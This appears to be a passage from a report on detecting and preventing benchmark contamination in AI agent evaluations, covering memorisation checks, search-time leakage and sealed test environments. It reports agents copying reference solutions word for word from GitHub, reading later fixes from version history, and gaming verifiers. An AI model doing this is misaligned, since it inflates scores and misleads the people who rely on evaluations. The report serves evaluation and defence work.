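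Two models had to name the files that needed changing. GPT-4.1 named a correct file among its three guesses for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the comparison bugs, but with 100 pairs the 95% interval for the gap ran from −3 to 23 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's gap was seven points, with an interval from −7 to 21. The comparison bugs were also public, so the models may have remembered some of those fixes too, which would make the gaps smaller.

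Yang and colleagues first excluded about half of the pairs because at least one of the two bug reports in each named a file that needed changing. Otherwise, a model could have read the file name in the report and been counted as remembering it.

### Comparing solutions with the reference

Auditors who cannot question a model about its training can check whether its solutions look copied. *SWE Atlas*, by Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), includes 70 tasks in which agents reorganise existing code and 90 in which they write tests. For each passing solution, the researchers compared the set of added lines, $A$, with the lines added in the reference solution, $R$:

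$$J = \frac{|A\cap R|}{|A\cup R|}.$$

This *Jaccard similarity* is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets that share nothing. On the reorganising tasks, it averaged 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On the test-writing tasks, the averages were between 0.08 and 0.11. Raghavendra and colleagues found no clear evidence of memorisation, though they say the check cannot prove there was none.

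The test-writing result is reassuring, but the other result is harder to interpret. If two solutions have the same number of lines, a similarity of 0.51 means that they share about two thirds of them. Much of that overlap may not come from copying, because moving existing code to a specified place leaves little room for variety. But the average could also include some copied solutions. If a tenth of the solutions were identical to the reference and the rest averaged 0.46, the overall average would be 0.51. This method would also miss an agent that remembers the idea behind a fix but writes the code differently.

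Automatic detectors also need to be tested. Yang and colleagues built one that looked for exact lines from the accepted fix. Human reviewers judged that five of the replies they examined reproduced part of the fix, and the detector found only one of the five. Both of its alarms for DeepSeek-V4-Flash were false.

### Repeating the task in isolated sessions

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, tested whether a model gives the same answer every time, on the premise that a model that has memorized a solution will repeat it, while one that works it out will vary. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted nine SWE-bench Verified tasks five times each, in separate sessions. On two tasks, all five answers were identical and matched or nearly matched the developers' fix, and the model produced them within six seconds without any written analysis. On a third, the answers were almost identical but differed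 from the developers' fix, which Song attributes to memory of some other solution.

Three of the nine tasks were the ones in OpenAI's published examples. Opus 4.6 gave identical answers to two of them but produced five different solutions to the third, for which Opus 4.5 had quoted a comment. Song counts this as a false alarm in the earlier evidence. It could equally mean that the two versions of Claude memorized different things, or that a model can memorize a comment and still vary its code.

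The method is unreliable for short fixes. One of the two official fixes that Opus 4.6 repeated changes only the endings of two short text patterns, so a model could easily find the same solution five times by reasoning. Nine tasks and one model are also too few to show how often the method is wrong.

A team that already runs each task five times can make this comparison with little extra work, but it has to compare the solutions as well as the results, because an agent can pass all five runs with five different solutions.

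### Comparing old tasks with new ones

If a model does much better on tasks published before its training data ends than on later ones, contamination is a likely reason. This comparison needs no access to the model's answers, but it needs many tasks. Suppose half of the 50 tasks are old and half are new. The tasks in the two halves are different, so pairing cannot reduce the noise. At a pass rate of about 70%, the smallest gap that the comparison has an 80% chance of detecting is

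$$(1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{0.21}{25}+\frac{0.21}{25}} \approx 0.36,$$

or 36 points. The invented agent could pass 20 of the old tasks and 15 of the new ones, a gap of 20 points, and chance would remain a reasonable explanation. If five of the 25 old tasks had leaked to an agent that passes two thirds of tasks without help, the expected gap would be under seven points. Detecting that would take about 740 tasks in each half.

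Even a clear gap may have other causes, since newer tasks may be harder or come from less familiar projects. The training cutoff date is also often unknown. Yang and colleagues found no documented date for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

### Answers found during the test

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that search the web to answer medical questions. It distinguishes three levels of leakage: the search results point to a site that may host the benchmark, the agent opens a page containing the question, or the agent opens a page containing both the question and the answer.

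The study's main agent, Tongyi Deep Research, found both the question and its answer online for about a quarter of 2,089 questions from MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions. The study's figures imply that the agent answered about 95% of those correctly and about 85% of the rest. If the leaked questions were no easier than the others, the leak raised its total score by roughly 2.5 points. Finding pages with only the question did not consistently help.

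The largest score inflation Wang and colleagues report is 4%, on 149 questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. But the agent found explicit answers to only three of these questions, which could have raised its score by at most two percentage points. The 4% seems to be the difference between the agent's score on all the questions (24.8%) and its score on those whose search results included no suspicious site (20.8%). It may have scored lower on the second group because those questions were harder.

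Another of their results shows that a large leak can matter little to a strong agent. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without. Another agent, Valyu, found none of the MedQA answers, apparently because it searches scientific sources instead of the general web. But its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from those sources.

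These leaks are easier to detect than memorized answers because the run leaves a record, but detection is imperfect. On one set of questions, the language model that checked for visible answers had no false positives but missed a sixth of the leaks. Records from commercial agents often show only the pages visited, not the full searches. An agent may also find an answer without using it. In one run logged in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the result in a published copy of the benchmark and continued without it.

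### Retrieval on SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 partly because the company's recall probe had found fewer and milder cases there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. But a recall probe cannot show whether an agent will look up the answers. While preparing version 2 of the benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model with an open network connection had copied reference solutions word for word from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. When they blocked access to GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

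The other 114 tasks are worth 15.6 points on a benchmark of 731. Some might have failed on any second attempt. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a parallel study that Dan and colleagues cite, suggests how many. After its builders blocked leaks and repaired some tasks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. Chance alone should produce about as many changes in each direction, so chance explains only a small part of the loss.

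Agents look up solutions more often in some tests than in others. In later tests with internet access, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own project in 25. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra and colleagues also gave agents internet access and found such lookups in four of 210 attempts by two models, and all four failed.

The formula for the largest possible increase gives very different results in these cases:

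| Case | Share of tasks leaked | Failure rate without the leak | Largest increase, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented agent, five leaked tasks | 10% | 33% | 3.3 |
| Gemini Deep Research on MedQA | 60% | about 3% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.2 on 31 near-impossible tasks | 6.2% | close to 100% | 6.2 |
| Leading model on SWE-Bench Pro | 48% | 32% | 15.6 |

The number of leaked tasks alone is therefore a poor measure of how much the leaks affected the score. Auditors also need to rerun the agent on those tasks without access to the answers.

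### Answers left in the environment

Such a rerun is easiest when the answer is in the test environment, because builders can remove it without changing anything else. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* describes this comparison for SWE-Bench Pro, whose published environments could still contain later versions of the code. The agent gets the same files in both runs, except that one copy lacks those later versions.

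*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports a similar cleanup of 300 tasks in several programming languages. The original environments had kept later fixes for every project not written in Python. After the cleanup, none of the eight models scored higher. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0, so the leak had changed the gaps between models as well as their scores.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) points out that the web and the version history both lead to the same fix, so builders have to block both. Dan and colleagues also caught agents gaming the verifier in other ways, and now grade every solution in a fresh copy of the environment.

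### What protects a small benchmark

No single measure covers all three routes.

| Measure | Training data | Web search | Test environment | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private tasks | Protects while they stay secret | Protects while they stay secret | No protection | Outsiders cannot check the tasks |
| Marker strings | Helps if developers filter their data | No protection | No protection | Copies may lack the marker |
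| Fresh tasks | Protects until the next training | Little protection if the fix is public | No protection | Small sets, hard to compare over time |
| Sealed environment | No protection | Protects | Protects if builders also remove stored answers | Excludes legitimate research |

*Private tasks* work best when their solutions have never been public. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) uses newly written tasks, keeps 76 of the 100 private, and checks them for similarity to 93 public benchmark datasets. OpenAI also recommends privately written tasks, but acknowledges that they take a lot of resources.

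Keeping tasks private makes their errors harder to find. Outsiders found many of τ-bench's faulty reference solutions because they could read them. Independent reviewers who agree to keep the tasks secret can replace some of this scrutiny. Publishing a sample helps readers judge the style of the tasks, but comparing scores on the public and private tasks is a weak test for leaks. With 24 public and 76 private tasks, and an agent that scores about 70%, the gap would have to be about 30 points to be detected reliably.

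*Marker strings*, often called canary strings, are unique strings that builders put in benchmark files so that developers can find those files and exclude them from training data. They are easy to add, but they work only if every developer filters carefully. They also fail if someone copies a task without its marker, and if a task is based on a public bug fix, the original fix never had one. OpenAI also suggests password protection, which keeps out web crawlers. Wang and colleagues recommend requiring users to register and forbidding them to republish the tasks.

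*Fresh tasks* keep answers from reaching the agent through training, as long as the tasks are newer than the model's training data. But the supply is limited, and a set that is new to one model may be old enough to appear in the next model's training data. If builders replace all 50 tasks every few months, successive agents are scored on different tasks. The smallest detectable gap between two agents then rises from about 21 points to 26, and higher scores on a set that happens to be easier can be mistaken for progress. Rerunning the older agent on the new tasks restores the paired comparison, if the older model is still available.

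In a *sealed environment*, the agent can reach only what the test requires. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues block all network access except the connection to the model and remove later fixes from the version history. This is the most practical protection for tasks that are already public, but they note that it cannot stop a model from using what it memorised in training.

Sealing also changes the task. Programmers normally look things up, and some bug reports link to pages or images that a sealed agent cannot open. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) accepts this loss of context because it considers leaks the greater risk. When an agent's settings cannot block access to the version history, the paper counts a successful run as a failure if the agent used certain commands to inspect that history. This rule may fail an agent that was only reading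 about older changes.

Cutting off all search would remove the skill that a benchmark for research agents is supposed to measure. Wang and colleagues propose instead giving every agent the same closed collection of sources to search. Benchmark builders can then check the collection for answers before the test, and differences between search engines no longer affect the comparison.
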